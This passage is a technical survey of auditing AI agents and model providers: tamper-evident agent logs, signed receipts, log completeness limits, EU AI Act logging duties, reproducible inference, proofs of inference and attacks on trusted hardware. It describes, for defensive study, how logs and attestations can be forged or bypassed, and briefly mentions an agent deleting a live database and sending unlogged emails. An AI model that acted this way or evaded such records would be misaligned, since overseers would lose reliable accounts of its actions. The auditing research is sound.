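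A company that signs each root cannot easily deny later having issued it. But the company can still rewrite the log and sign the new root. In the system that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, someone with full access could rewrite the whole audit table, and only a digest stored elsewhere would reveal the change. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that a log the operator controls does not remove the need to trust the operator.

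The company therefore has to give its roots to someone else, such as an auditor or a timestamping service that signs each root with the time. It could also publish them on a blockchain or in a transparency log, a public Merkle log whose roots independent witnesses also sign. Web browsers have relied on transparency logs for years to expose fraudulent website certificates. Publishing a root in either place is called anchoring, and it reveals none of the entries.

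In the refund example, different people can catch different changes:

| Change | Who can detect it |
|---|---|
| A hacker edits entry 5 but not the stored digests | Anyone who recomputes the digests |
| The company deletes entries 7 and 8 and signs a shorter log | Anyone who has the root for eight entries |
| The company edits entry 5, recomputes everything and signs a new root | Anyone who has the old root |
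| The company shows a customer one version and a regulator another | The two of them, if they compare roots, or whichever one has a version that does not match the published root |
| The agent sends an email that never enters the log | Nobody, from the log alone |

### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine all these parts in a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python, published in September 2026. They want it to settle disputes such as who was responsible when a coding agent deleted a company's live database. For each action, the recorder has eight fields:

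- Intent: the tool and arguments that the model proposed. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning.
- Policy evaluation: which rules checked the proposal, in which version, and what they decided.
- Human approval: who approved the action, when, and what request they saw.
- Execution: the command that actually ran.
- Effects: the result, error or change that followed.
- Context: the documents and earlier results that the agent had used, with digests.
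- Code: the versions of the agent and its tools.
- Delegation: which other agent asked for the action, if any, and with what authority.

Recording intent separately from execution lets an investigator see whether the software changed the model's request before running it. The fields also make searches more precise. In one invented incident, a text search of an ordinary log for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant, while a search of the right field returned only that one.

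The recorder groups events into batches, usually of 100, and builds a Merkle tree for each. It then hashes each tree's root together with the previous hash and publishes the new hash on a blockchain. The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes of storage instead of 272. The event that completes a batch takes up to about 30 milliseconds because the recorder has to prepare a blockchain transaction.

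Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30, or $6,885 at the fees they assumed for Ethereum's main network. They measured the computation on a test network but assumed the fees, so the real price could be quite different. Smaller batches cost more but leave events exposed for less time before anchoring. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves events exposed for up to 100 seconds. Batches of ten reduce this to ten seconds and raise the price from $2.30 to $22.95.

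To test detection, the researchers edited, deleted and reordered events at ten positions in a synthetic log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone missed edits and deletions of the last event, because no later link covered it. The Merkle trees caught these. Only the comparison with published roots detected a forked log, in which two versions share a beginning and then diverge. With every layer enabled, the system caught all the tampering and raised no false alarms.

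These results confirm that the code does what the mathematics predicts, but they don't measure how often a real attacker would get caught. An attacker who controls the machine could also recompute the tree for the latest batch before its root is published.

Such an attacker could also write false entries from then on. If the attacker refunds $400 and records $40, the recorder encodes the false entry, adds it to the chain and anchors it like any other. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore promise to protect only the entries recorded before the attack.

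### Keeping a log without keeping the secrets

Agent logs can contain personal data, which companies may have to delete. The Flight Recorder encrypts the content of each event, stores it separately, and puts only a digest of that content in the log. Each event has its own key, so a company can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. The protection is weaker if a court orders the company to hand over the key for a whole batch, because anyone with that key can derive the key for every event in the batch.

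*aiAuthZ* uses the same separation to erase old data. A clean-up program deletes the encrypted content but keeps the digest and the decision, so the chain still passes its check.

Beshane points out that a digest does not always hide the data it was computed from. If an entry contained only a refund of less than $100, anyone could hash all 10,000 possible amounts and see which one matched the digest.

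### Events that never reach the log

Log completeness means that every event is in the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude it from their goals. If an action bypasses the recorder, no hash or signature reveals the omission, because the recorded entries are still consistent with each other.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that an auditor who reads only an agent's log, its signatures and its anchored roots can never safely conclude that every email the agent sent had approval. The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, the agent sends emails a and b, both with approval, and logs them. In the second, it also sends email c without approval and leaves it out of the log. The records are identical in both histories, so the auditor must give the same verdict on both, and a verdict that every email had approval would be false in the second.

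According to *Mandato* (2026), an auditor with the log and its timestamped checkpoints can verify completeness without trusting the operator. This claim is reasonable if completeness means that nobody has removed an entry since the last checkpoint, but Zhao's argument implies that the auditor cannot verify that the log includes everything the agent did. Zhang's system, PunkGo, is designed to record every action that passes through a small trusted program on the user's own computer. Its completeness therefore depends on no action bypassing that program, the same assumption a gate requires. Zhang does not claim protection against someone with full administrator rights.

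Logs miss events even when nobody attacks them. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that call tools for a model and record what happens. They examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. In a test with one harness, aider, they added a hash chain, then made the harness leave out a model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain still passed its check in all 28 runs.

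SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks again, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs, 19 of 28 records were missing tool calls that the model had made. Each record looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a separate ledger of the messages between the harness and the model.

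Careful reading does not reliably reveal altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people whether the records had been altered. Claude Sonnet 5 detected 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean records. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the clean records. A panel of people detected 37% of the changes. Comparing records with the outside ledger worked far better, finding 64 of 66 alterations and flagging none of 84 clean records in a test with rules fixed in advance.

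### Testing a claim against several records

An auditor can apply the same idea to a company's claims. Zhao gives the hypothetical example of a firm that says "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. Zhao first narrows the claim to emails with attachments in March 2026, and requires that each be approved in advance, with the approval naming the recipient and the file's digest. Three separate programs provide the evidence: the agent's log, the server that issues approvals, and the gateway that delivers the mail.

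- For one email, all three records agree, so this email met the policy.
- Another has a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no approval on the server. If the server's records are complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim.
- For a third, the server's log for that hour no longer exists. Nobody can tell whether a person approved it.
- The gateway also shows four emails from the agent's account where the agent's log has only three. The agent may have sent the extra one, but a person with access to the account may have done so.

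Such a claim is much easier to disprove than to support, because a single genuine violation disproves it, while support requires evidence that the independent record includes every email sent. Even a complete set of records would not show whether the person who approved an email had read it.

Zhao assumes that the agent's team cannot alter the gateway's log. This assumption may be realistic if another department runs the gateway. That separation offers less protection if the company's management controls both departments and wants to hide something.

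### Who signs the record

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, compares systems that issue signed receipts for agents' actions. In the Agent Passport System, the agent signs its own receipts. Pipelock signs them with a separate program that the operator runs beside the agent. In Sello, Figuera's own design from May 2026, the service that receives the agent's request signs the receipt.

| Who signs | Example | Can a hijacked agent forge receipts? | Can the operator? |
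|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Agent Passport System | Yes | Yes |
| The operator's separate program | Pipelock | No, if it cannot reach the key | Yes |
| The receiving service | Sello | No | Only with the service's help or its stolen key |

In Sello, a refund would work as follows:

1. The agent sends the payment company a refund request with an authorization token. The token contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner, and the token's issuer has signed it, so the agent cannot swap in another key.
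2. The payment company checks the token and carries out or refuses the request. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and digests of the request and the result.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and publishes it in a transparency log.
4. The owner searches the log for the token's digest, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

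If the agent's log shows a request for $40 but the agent asked for $400, the request in the log will not match the digest in the receipt. The agent and its operator cannot forge a matching receipt because they don't have the payment company's key.

Someone who steals that key can forge receipts and backdate them to before the theft. Sello therefore dates each receipt by when the transparency log accepted it, not by the time written in it. The owner rejects any receipt that the log accepted after the payment company revoked the key. Forgeries accepted between the theft and the revocation still pass.

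Creating a receipt took 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, and checking one took 0.28. These times exclude network delays because Figuera used a simulated transparency log.

Receiver signatures give the owner an independent record of some actions, but the record can be incomplete. An agent that deletes files on its own machine, or uses a service that does not issue receipts, leaves nothing in the log. Figuera calls this suppression. A service can also collude with the operator and sign a receipt for something that never happened. If a transaction involves several services, the owner can check whether they all recorded it, but this gives no guarantee.

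The owner may also fail to find receipts that exist, because a log operator could return some matching receipts and withhold others. An inclusion proof shows only that a given receipt is in the log. To guard against withholding, the owner could download the whole log, which is slow, or have every receipt sent to several independent logs.

Sello had no users when Figuera described it, and services have little reason to issue receipts that benefit other companies' customers. A second record inside the same company, such as one from Zhao's mail gateway, is easier to arrange.

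### When a decision counts as recorded

When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually keeps the data in memory before saving it to disk. If the power fails before the data is saved, the data is lost. A gate that allows a payment immediately and records its decision in the background may therefore leave no record of that decision.

In an August 2026 study, Beshane measured how much waiting for records to reach the disk slows a prototype that checks each request against a policy, records the decision and returns a signed receipt. The receipt shows whether the operating system had reported the record as written to disk. With four requests running in parallel, the median time per request rose from 142 microseconds without waiting to 16 milliseconds with waiting, about 113 times as long. Throughput fell from about 27,000 requests per second to 242.

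Much of the 16 milliseconds is spent waiting in a queue. The prototype saves records one at a time to keep them in order, and the median was only about 4 milliseconds when requests also came one at a time. Databases often reduce this delay by saving several records with one disk write. Four milliseconds hardly matters for an agent that waits seconds for a model's answer, but it would matter for a busy service with thousands of requests per second. The Flight Recorder's 48 microseconds almost certainly do not include this kind of delay.

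A client who keeps the receipt can later demand that the company produce the matching record, so it is risky for the company to delete a decision it has acknowledged. This protection does not cover requests for which the company never issued a receipt. Beshane's design also has no outside witness, so the company could restore an older copy of the whole log or keep two versions. The signature does not show that the policy program or the AI model named in the record actually ran.

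Beshane's earlier work shows why such claims need checking. A previous paper on the same system reported performance that its released code did not reproduce. The code also included a dummy circuit for cryptographic proofs that was unrelated to the policy decisions. Beshane has since removed the circuit.

### Signed photographs and software

Companies use the same methods to record where files come from. C2PA, a standard from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, covers images, video and other media. A camera, an editing program or an AI image generator attaches a signed list of statements, such as when the image was taken, how it was edited and whether AI made it. The list contains a digest of the image, so if someone changes the image afterwards, the digest no longer matches.

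A valid signature does not make the signed statements true. In 2025 a photographer showed that Nikon's Z6III camera would sign a picture it had not taken. The photographer used the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which can combine a new shot with an image already on the memory card. The cryptography worked correctly, but the camera signed a false claim. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

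Anyone can also remove the list from a file, and many websites do so automatically when users upload pictures. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence of whether a picture is real.

The in-toto system records each step that turns source code into a finished program. The project's owner signs a plan that names the steps and who may carry them out. Whoever performs a step signs the digests of the files that went in and came out. A user can then check that the program came from the approved source code, through the approved steps, with no file swapped between steps. Sigstore makes signing easier by tying short-lived keys to ordinary accounts, such as email accounts. It lists the signatures in a public transparency log called Rekor, where developers can look for signatures made in their name without their knowledge.

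A valid signature does not reveal tampering that happened before signing, as the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds showed. Intruders changed the company's build system so that it inserted a back door into updates for its network-management software. SolarWinds signed the updates with its genuine key, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. A signed record from the build system might not have helped, since the intruders controlled that system. Comparing the updates with an independent build of the same source code could have revealed the back door, just as Dai and colleagues' outside ledger revealed gaps in an agent's record.

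### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed legal duties to keep logs of AI systems. These duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment or credit scoring and some that are safety components of products such as medical devices.

*Article 12* requires such systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, to monitor it after sale, and to supervise its operation. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the law gives a minimum list:

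- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

Under *Article 19*, providers must keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. This covers only logs the provider controls. Zhang points out that if people run agents on their own computers, there may be no company that controls a log.

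Neither duty applied yet in early December 2026. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for the regulated products covered by Annex I. A system already on the market by then comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

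The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Zhao reports that a European standard on logging was still awaiting approval in late September, while an international one had reached its final draft.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not require hash chains, signatures or an outside witness, and it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company could apparently meet its wording with an ordinary log that its own staff can edit. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not satisfy the Article when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor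 handovers or weak supervision. A hiring system's log might show that a recruiter clicked "approve" but not that the recruiter had only three seconds to look at the application.

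## Evidence of which model produced an output

A hiring system's log may list a particular model as having ranked the applicants, but neither the log nor its signatures can show that this model did the ranking. The company that runs the model may have used a smaller one to save money.

The full claim is that model M produced output y from input x under certain settings, including the numerical precision of the model's weights and the rules for choosing each token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) lists ways a provider could make this claim false without the customer noticing. The provider could compress the weights more than advertised, cut the answer short, or choose tokens with different randomness than promised.

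Some breaches are accidents. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions tests of companies that serve Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to the reference version in how they called tools. It also mentions a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and stopped the model from choosing the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions.

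An auditor can look for such breaches by rerunning the model, checking a cryptographic proof, or relying on a chip that signs a statement of what it ran.

### Why a second run can differ from the first

Running the model again sounds easy, but an honest second run may produce a different text. The cause is rounding. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with three numbers in a 16-bit format that many models use:

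```
(65504 + (−65504)) + 1  =  0 + 1             =  1
65504 + ((−65504) + 1)  =  65504 + (−65504)  =  0
```

In this format, neighbouring numbers of that size are 32 apart. The exact result of −65504 + 1 is −65503, which the format cannot represent, so the computer rounds it back to −65504.

A language model adds up long lists of products. GPUs, the processors that run most models, split each list into parts, add up the parts separately and then combine the results. The software chooses the fastest split, which depends on the batch, meaning the requests that the server is handling together. The split affects rounding, so the rounding errors in one customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the other requests affected the result only through the size of the batch,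 never through their content.

These errors are tiny, but when two tokens have almost the same score, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that choice. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and again in changing batches. The two versions of an answer usually agreed for hundreds of tokens, then had almost nothing in common after the first mismatch. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a Qwen3 model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the token with the highest score, and produced 80 different texts.

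### Making the output repeatable

One remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. GPU software consists of small programs, also called kernels, that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Batch-invariant kernels always add in the same order, but they are slower because they can't split the work to suit each workload. In tests by Gond and colleagues, a batch-invariant kernel for matrix multiplication reached 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for the standard one. Across whole workloads, the serving software SGLang lost 24% to 36% of its throughput in its repeatable mode. Better engineering may reduce the slowdown, since the Chinese company DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the batch-invariant kernels in its V4 models.

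LLM-42 avoids most of this cost by generating tokens the fast way and then checking them:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens with ordinary kernels and changing batches, but does not send them to the customer yet.
2. It runs those tokens through the model again, all at once. This second pass always handles the same number of tokens, so the kernels always add in the same order.
3. If the second pass picks the same tokens, the server releases them.
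4. If not, the server keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the next one from the second pass, and discards the rest.

Suppose the answer so far is "The" and the fast method continues with "refund is due". If the second pass gives "refund" and then "was", the server keeps "refund", replaces "is" with "was", discards "due" and continues from there. It also replaces the intermediate results stored during the fast run, because rounding errors in them could affect later tokens.

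More than half of the requests never needed a correction. In the worst workload, the server had to regenerate 11% of the tokens. Providers can also limit the checking to customers who ask for it. When one of 11 running requests had to be repeatable, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 415 for SGLang in its repeatable mode and 931 for SGLang without repeatability. These results come from a single model with 8 billion parameters.

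LLM-42's checks run on the provider's own server, so they prove nothing to an outsider. But they could let an auditor with the same weights, software and type of GPU repeat the run and compare the texts exactly.

### Recomputing every bit on other hardware

An auditor may not own the type of GPU that produced the output, and different types round differently. Badash and colleagues give a short multiplication whose result is 0 on one NVIDIA GPU and 0.0020 on another. They worked out how three generations of NVIDIA chips order and round their sums, then reproduced large matrix multiplications bit for bit on a CPU.

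Cankaya does the same for nearly everything a model computes. His program imitates four types of NVIDIA GPU on ordinary processors. For one block of a small Qwen3 model, it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers that he compared. He concludes that ordinary GPU software is repeatable without special settings if the provider records five things:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the format used
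- how the provider divided the model among GPUs
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each step

The exceptions were a few kernels that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Among the models he tested, this made only Kimi K2 Thinking's results unrepeatable. The imitation does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most leading models.

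Imitating a GPU is slow, so an auditor would check a random sample. If one record in 1,000 is false, recomputing 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, however many millions of records there are. Cankaya estimates that doing this daily for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take at least 30 large server processors. The provider could store a digest of one result from the last layer instead of every intermediate number, because nearly any earlier change would alter the digest.

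Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is interested in agreements between rival states to limit AI development. Under such an agreement, a state might secretly process extra requests in the same batch as the declared ones. With ordinary kernels, the larger batch would often leave traces in the rounding errors. Batch-invariant kernels would remove those traces, so inspectors might prefer that states not use them.

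### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues accept that two runs will differ slightly and measure the difference. A model gives every possible next token a score. Many systems then add random noise to each score and choose the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a number that always produces the same sequence of random values. If the auditor has the seed, the auditor's run adds the same noise as the original run.

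Suppose a model is writing a decision letter and two tokens are in contention:

| Token | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| approved | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| rejected | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

An honest provider returns "rejected". If the provider returned "approved" instead, the token would get a penalty of 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3. Rounding errors might explain a penalty of 0.01 but hardly one of 0.3. The auditor averages the penalties over many tokens and compares the result with the average from runs known to be honest. This check takes much less time than generating the answer, because the auditor can run the whole finished text through the model at once.

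In honest runs, over 98% of the tokens matched exactly. The researchers then tested 4-bit quantisation, a common way to save money by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. With about 300 tokens, the method separated compressed from honest runs almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). A milder compression of the model's stored intermediate results took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With one mixture-of-experts model on mixed hardware, averaging the penalties could not reveal a slight increase in randomness, but other ways of combining them could.

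Using the seed also makes the test harder to cheat. A simpler test measures only how probable the provider's tokens are under the real model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by adjusting the randomness of a compressed model until its tokens were, on average, as probable as the real model's, but this method did not defeat the test that uses the shared seed. The customer or auditor should choose the seed, because the provider could otherwise try many seeds until one gave an answer it liked.

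A provider can also send a short summary of the model's internal values with each answer. With these summaries, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation, and no shared seed was needed. The summaries show that the provider ran the model on the text, but they don't show that the model generated it, because the provider could write any text, run the real model over it and send genuine summaries.

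All these comparisons require the model's weights. Anyone can therefore check a provider of an open-weight model, and a company can check its own servers, but outsiders cannot check a model whose weights are secret. Auditors also need the provider to cooperate on the random seeds used to generate answers. Without that cooperation, they can request answers generated without randomness, but a provider could use the real model for those requests and a different one for the rest.

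*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) adds a financial penalty to recomputation. An operator puts down a deposit, runs the model on a fixed type of GPU and publishes an encrypted record. Anyone can dispute the result within a set period. A committee then repeats the run on protected hardware and votes on whether the output is identical, and an operator who loses the vote forfeits money. The company behind the system says one honest checker is enough to detect fraud, but the design for punishing it assumes that honest members control at least two thirds of the committee's deposits.

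### How a cryptographic proof of a model run works

A cryptographic proof lets a customer check the run without repeating it and, in some systems, without seeing the weights. It is a certificate for the computation. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, describe the usual arrangement, which has four parts:

1. Commitment. The provider publishes a short value computed from the weights. It cannot later find different weights that match this value.
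2. Circuit. Both sides write the model's calculation as a fixed list of additions and multiplications. Tables of permitted values take care of other functions, such as exponentials.
3. Proof. The provider runs the model and constructs a proof that the committed weights, the customer's input and the returned answer satisfy every step of the circuit.
4. Verification. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the answer.

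Many of these systems rely on sumcheck, a method for checking a huge sum without adding it up. For example, the provider might claim that the values of h(a, b) = 1 + 3a + 2ab for all combinations of a and b in {0, 1} add up to 12.

1. The provider adds up over b only and sends the result, 2 + 8a. The customer checks that its values at a = 0 and a = 1, which are 2 and 10, add up to 12.
2. The customer picks a random number for a, say 5. The expression gives 2 + 8 × 5 = 42. The provider now sends the formula with a = 5, which is 16 + 10b, and the customer checks that 16 + 26 = 42.
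3. The customer picks a random b, say 7, which gives 86. This must equal h(5, 7). The customer gets that single value from the commitment, with a proof that it is genuine.

If the provider had claimed a total of 13, it would have needed a false expression in step 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at a random point the false line almost certainly gives a wrong value. Every later step then starts from a false claim, and the last claim contradicts the commitment. A sum of a million terms takes only 20 rounds. In practice, the provider gets the random numbers by hashing the earlier messages, so it can produce the whole proof alone.

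The calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime, so it risks an error like the overflow in the absolute-value function. Solberg's prime is about 2^31, and a single sum inside a model can reach 2^29 or more. If a sum exceeded the prime and wrapped round, a wrong calculation could satisfy the circuit. Solberg therefore proves bounds that keep every value in range.

The proofs also require integer arithmetic. According to *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), imitating the usual rounded arithmetic could make proving more than 1,200 times slower. The provider therefore has to convert the model to integers and serve that slightly different version. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.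 The proof covers the integer version, so the provider should also report how well that version performs.

### What the proofs cost

Published proving times are easy to misread because they use different units. Karvonen and colleagues report that zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed 803 seconds to prove one forward pass, meaning one run of the network. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) reports that this pass covered 2,048 tokens. One pass over a finished answer can check all its tokens together, so the proof took about 0.4 seconds per token. Karvonen and colleagues also repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days, but this multiplies 803 seconds by 2,000, which assumes a separate proof for every token.

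The table also includes a figure from *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) for zkPyTorch and a measurement of zkGPT by Sanjaya and colleagues. Solberg gives the figures for his own system, Sable, and for Anthropic's FlashProve.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | A pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | Llama 3, 8 billion | One token | 150 seconds |
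| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 64 tokens | 148 seconds |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | A window of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 |

The hardware differs too. zkGPT ran on ordinary processors, where generating the same 64 tokens without a proof took less than a tenth of a second. Sanjaya and colleagues sped up zkGPT by as much as 6.84 times by splitting the proof into parts that separate processors can work on. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, though some of that gain comes from a newer GPU.

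Some reported proving times are projections. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) suggests that proving a run of GPT-2 might take about two minutes on 12 GPUs, but Wang measured complete transformer blocks only up to a sixth of GPT-2's width.

Proving an output still takes much longer than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as Solberg's own integer software takes to generate it. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. At public GPU prices, a Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. That price may be acceptable for a medical or legal decision but not for every chat message.

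The two newest systems also prove different things. A Sable proof covers the whole answer, including the random choices and the point where the answer stops. The proof is about 141 MB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Each proof also reveals some information about the model's weights. About 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a secret model, so Solberg recommends the system only for open models.

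Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. The proofs keep the weights secret (zero knowledge) and are only about 19 MB. Solberg, who has a rival system, points out that by default a proof checks only one token, the most likely one after the 1,024 tokens in the window. An optional setting checks every token of an answer, but by a looser standard. Solberg also notes that FlashProve does not check random choices, and that if the provider cuts an answer short, it still passes as a shorter answer.

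Anthropic's team proved in Lean that FlashProve's protocol is sound and keeps the weights secret. They tested the programs that carry it out but did not prove them correct, so those programs are part of the trusted base. Each commitment to the weights can be used for at most 688,127 batches before secrecy is at risk. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a design without this limit, in which the work depends only on the weights that a request uses. The design needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or almost 13 terabytes for Llama 4 Maverick.

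### Checking only a sample

A provider can reduce the computation needed for proofs by proving only some of its answers. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), an auditor poses as an ordinary customer and later demands proofs for the answers it received. The provider records a commitment for every answer before the auditor demands a proof, so it cannot change its account of a run afterwards. The method reduced throughput by about 1%.

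Each proof measures how far the scores in the actual run were from those of an ideal, unrounded run of the committed model, so the method works with ordinary rounded arithmetic. It can also reveal false bills. Some companies charge customers for reasoning tokens they never see, so they can't tell from the answer whether the token count was inflated.

A few thousand weak checks can be enough to catch a cheating provider. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests, and each check recognises only 1% of the false answers but never accuses an honest provider. About 3,000 checks then give a 95% chance of catching it. This result assumes that the provider cannot recognise the auditor's requests and cheats often enough to save a significant amount of money. A provider that altered one answer for one particular customer would probably not be caught.

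*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a sample of the calculation behind a single answer. The provider builds a Merkle tree over all the intermediate numbers of the run and sends the customer the root. The customer picks a number at random from the last layer, asks for all the numbers that fed into it, and recomputes it from those numbers and the committed weights. The customer then picks one of those numbers, checks it the same way, and continues back to the input.

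Following a path matters because a false run often differs from a true one only in the late layers. If the customer checked a single number from anywhere in the network, it would probably come from an early layer and look correct.

According to Anchuri and colleagues, the protocol adds milliseconds of work for the provider, compared with minutes for a full cryptographic proof, although the protocol's proofs are somewhat larger. Its guarantee is also weaker, because it aims only to detect a provider that used a model with substantially different behaviour. It does not prove that every step was correct, so a provider that falsified a few numbers might go undetected if the random path missed them. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways to forge a convincing run, and all failed, but a better attack might succeed. The protocol also reveals the numbers it checks, so it does not keep the model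 secret.

They also describe a method that needs less computation, for cases where two competing providers run the same model and at least one is honest. If the answers differ, a referee finds the first step on which the providers disagree by repeatedly halving the part of the calculation left to search, then checks only that step. Finding it in a calculation with a million steps takes about 20 rounds.

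### Chips that sign what they run

A provider can avoid most of the proving cost by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that protects a program and its memory from the rest of the machine. Guo and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. The evidence comes from an attestation, a signed statement by the chip about what it ran:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip and issues a certificate for the signing key that the chip derives from it.
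2. When the protected environment starts, a security processor inside the chip computes a digest of the software it has loaded. This digest is called the measurement.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement.
4. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the digest of the software they expected.

For this to identify a model, the measured software must also check the digest of the weights before it loads them. It must then sign each answer with a key that exists only inside the protected environment. Without that signature, the provider could show a genuine report and send an answer from another machine.

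*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, sets out what the customer has to trust. AMD must have built the chips without back doors, kept its root keys secret and written security firmware without exploitable flaws. The company that houses the machine must also not physically attack it. In most clouds, that company also runs the machine's ordinary software, which is untrusted under the design. The customer therefore has to assume that a company that might tamper with the software will not physically attack the hardware.

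### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers published several attacks that break this assumption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two of them, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. In both, the attacker places a device between the processor and its memory chips. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but identical data at the same address always produces identical encrypted data. Both attacks exploit these repetitions to extract secrets. A complete fix requires changing the processor's encryption hardware.

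*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that the TEE.fail attack gave attackers an Intel key used in attestation. Anyone with such a key could sign a convincing attestation report for a program that never ran in a protected environment. The paper also presents a software attack on one generation of AMD server processors that needs no added device. It extracts the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys, so an attacker could make an insecure machine appear fully updated.

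Manufacturers have only partly addressed the memory attacks. AMD has added protections against some aspects of them, but its design still relies on the host to prevent physical tampering. *TEE Anchor* points out that a well-guarded data centre makes such attacks harder. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) therefore proposes evidence of which data centre a protected machine is in. This helps when the suspect is an outsider or a small company renting machines from a large cloud, but much less when the provider under audit owns the data centre, because its own staff control physical access.

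*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of running models. Fifteen build on technology already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The risk of a physical attack may be acceptable for an ordinary business contract, because the attack could cost the provider more than it would save by using a cheaper model.

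### A faithful run can still give a wrong answer

Even perfect evidence about a run covers only the model, input and settings named in the claim. The input usually contains more than the customer typed. For example, a company may have added hidden instructions to recommend its own products, and the model would follow them in a run that matches the claim exactly. The customer can detect these instructions only if the evidence also reveals the full input or commits to instructions that someone has inspected.

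A commitment to the weights also does not describe how the model behaves. If someone trained a model to approve loans for one family, the provider could commit to those weights and prove that every biased decision was computed correctly. The commitment would help an auditor show that the provider used the same model throughout, but someone would still have to test the model to discover the bias.

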